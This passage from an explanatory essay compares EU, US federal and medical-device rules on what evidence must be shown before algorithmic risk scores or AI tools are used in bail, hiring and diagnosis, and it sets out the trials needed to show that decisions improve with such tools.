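The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data behind it, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The maker must also test the system against measures set in advance and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For most uses outside regulated products, the maker certifies its own compliance. Public bodies must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

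The Act does not require anyone to show that officials decide better with the system than without it. A maker could meet every requirement with a score that is as accurate as advertised but leads judges to make worse decisions.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed on 8 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for uses such as hiring and justice now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how makers should manage quality.

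Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time. This complaint is compatible with the one above, because the paperwork may overwhelm a small company and still leave out the comparison that matters most to a defendant. A regulator could address both complaints by requiring fewer documents and one good trial of the system.

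#### US federal agencies

The American rules come closer to requiring that comparison. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an Office of Management and Budget memo that binds the executive branch, sets these rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in decisions about reoffending, sentencing, parole and bail, or in diagnosis and federal hiring.

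Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world results and write an impact assessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and the possible effects of using the AI and of not using it. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, offer people human review and a chance to appeal.

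This policy comes close to the first view of the burden of proof, since it weighs the tool against the status quo and considers what is lost by not using it. But the standard of proof is low. An agency may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis", so a well-argued paragraph could be enough. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, although a pilot is the best time to collect evidence. Senior officials can also grant waivers, which agencies must summarise in public.

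Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the memo with the one it replaced, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. They expected sharp differences but found the two mostly alike, except that the new one drops duties concerning equity. Both require agencies to stop using a system that doesn't comply. Both also cover simple formulas fitted to data as well as complex models, so a department can't avoid the rules by arguing that its risk score is only a weighted sum. Friedler helped write the Biden memo, which may incline her to see its influence in its successor, but readers can check the shared provisions in the two texts.

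One change does affect the burden of proof. When agencies relied on qualitative analysis, the Biden memo told them to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The current memo calls only for a comparison with existing processes, so an agency need not consider whether something simpler would have worked.

Compliance has been uneven. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using noncompliant systems. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies about their progress. Some had finished, some had decided that their systems were not high-impact after all, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

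In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the justification for the decision, so the AI isn't a principal basis for it. Agencies can then skip the testing and impact assessment required for high-impact AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without facing any of these checks.

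He has a point, and the reasoning has another problem. If officials review every case so independently that the software hardly affects their decisions, it can save time but can't do much to correct their errors. If it does correct their errors, it is shaping their decisions and should be tested. The experiments with judges also give little reason to assume that reviewers overrule a tool in the right cases.

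The memo doesn't bind courts or state governments, so the best-known uses of COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment fall outside it. Rules about official adoption also don't cover every tool that people use. According to Lopes, a UNESCO survey found that 44 per cent of people in justice systems were already using tools such as ChatGPT in their work.

#### Medical devices

Medicine has the longest experience with requiring evidence before deployment, though it requires less than many people think. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

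The FDA requires makers of software that marks suspicious areas on a scan to provide test results showing that it improves doctors' performance. Makers usually do this with a study in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. Under an equivalent rule for risk scores, judges would decide the same files with and without the score, and courts could use it only if the judges decided better with it.

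Reader studies generally use old scans, with many more cancers than a doctor would see on a normal day, and they don't show whether patients live longer. Larger trials often come after the product is on sale, as the MASAI trial of breast-screening software did.

The American rules also have a large gap. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, provided it doesn't analyse images and the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The hiring guidance relies on the same idea. EU law requires makers of medical devices to evaluate clinical evidence and show that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it doesn't generally require a comparison of doctors with and without the device.

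| Rule | What the sponsor must do before use | Proof that people decide better with the tool? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks, document the system, test it against its own measures | No | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US federal memo, high-impact uses | Test the system and assess its expected benefit against the existing process | Partly, because a written argument can be enough | In force for executive agencies |
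| FDA, software that marks scans | Submit performance tests | Yes | In force |
| EU medical device law | Evaluate clinical evidence of benefit and risk | Not in general | In force |

The strictest rule on evidence before deployment applies to medicine, where mistakes are easiest to check because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually. Bail could have a similar rule, because courts record which defendants return for their hearings.

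### What each of the five claims needs

Each of the five claims in the argument from human error needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Judges err in some stated way.** For fatigue, this takes records from a court where nobody can influence the order of cases, an analysis plan written before anyone sees the results, and data that other researchers can check. To show that late rulings are mistakes, and not merely different, researchers also need to know what happened to people afterwards. For inconsistency, several judges can decide the same file.

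2. **The tool errs less on the same task.** Researchers should compare its forecasts with judges' decisions about the same people, at the same release rate, and use data from the place that will use the tool. Any measure of racial bias has to apply to both. The comparison must also deal with the people whom judges jailed, whose behaviour nobody saw.

3. **Decisions improve when judges use the tool.** This needs a trial that randomly assigns the score to some cases, with enough cases to detect a realistic benefit. It should count missed court dates, new crimes and days in jail, since a change in rulings alone may be no improvement. A second trial, in a court with harsher or more lenient judges, would show whether the result holds elsewhere. Someone should look again after several years, because Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits.

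4. **No simpler remedy would do as well.** A trial can test this by adding a third group of cases, in which judges get scheduled breaks, a one-page guideline or a public formula in place of the commercial score. It costs little more than a trial with two groups, and sponsors have an obvious reason to leave it out.

5. **The gain outweighs any new harm, and using the tool is legitimate.** A total of errors isn't enough here. Courts need to know who suffers the new ones, and how often people who challenge a score succeed. Someone accountable to voters has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are worth preventing one crime, because no trial can supply that number. Whether a state may use a secret score at all is a question for legislatures and courts.
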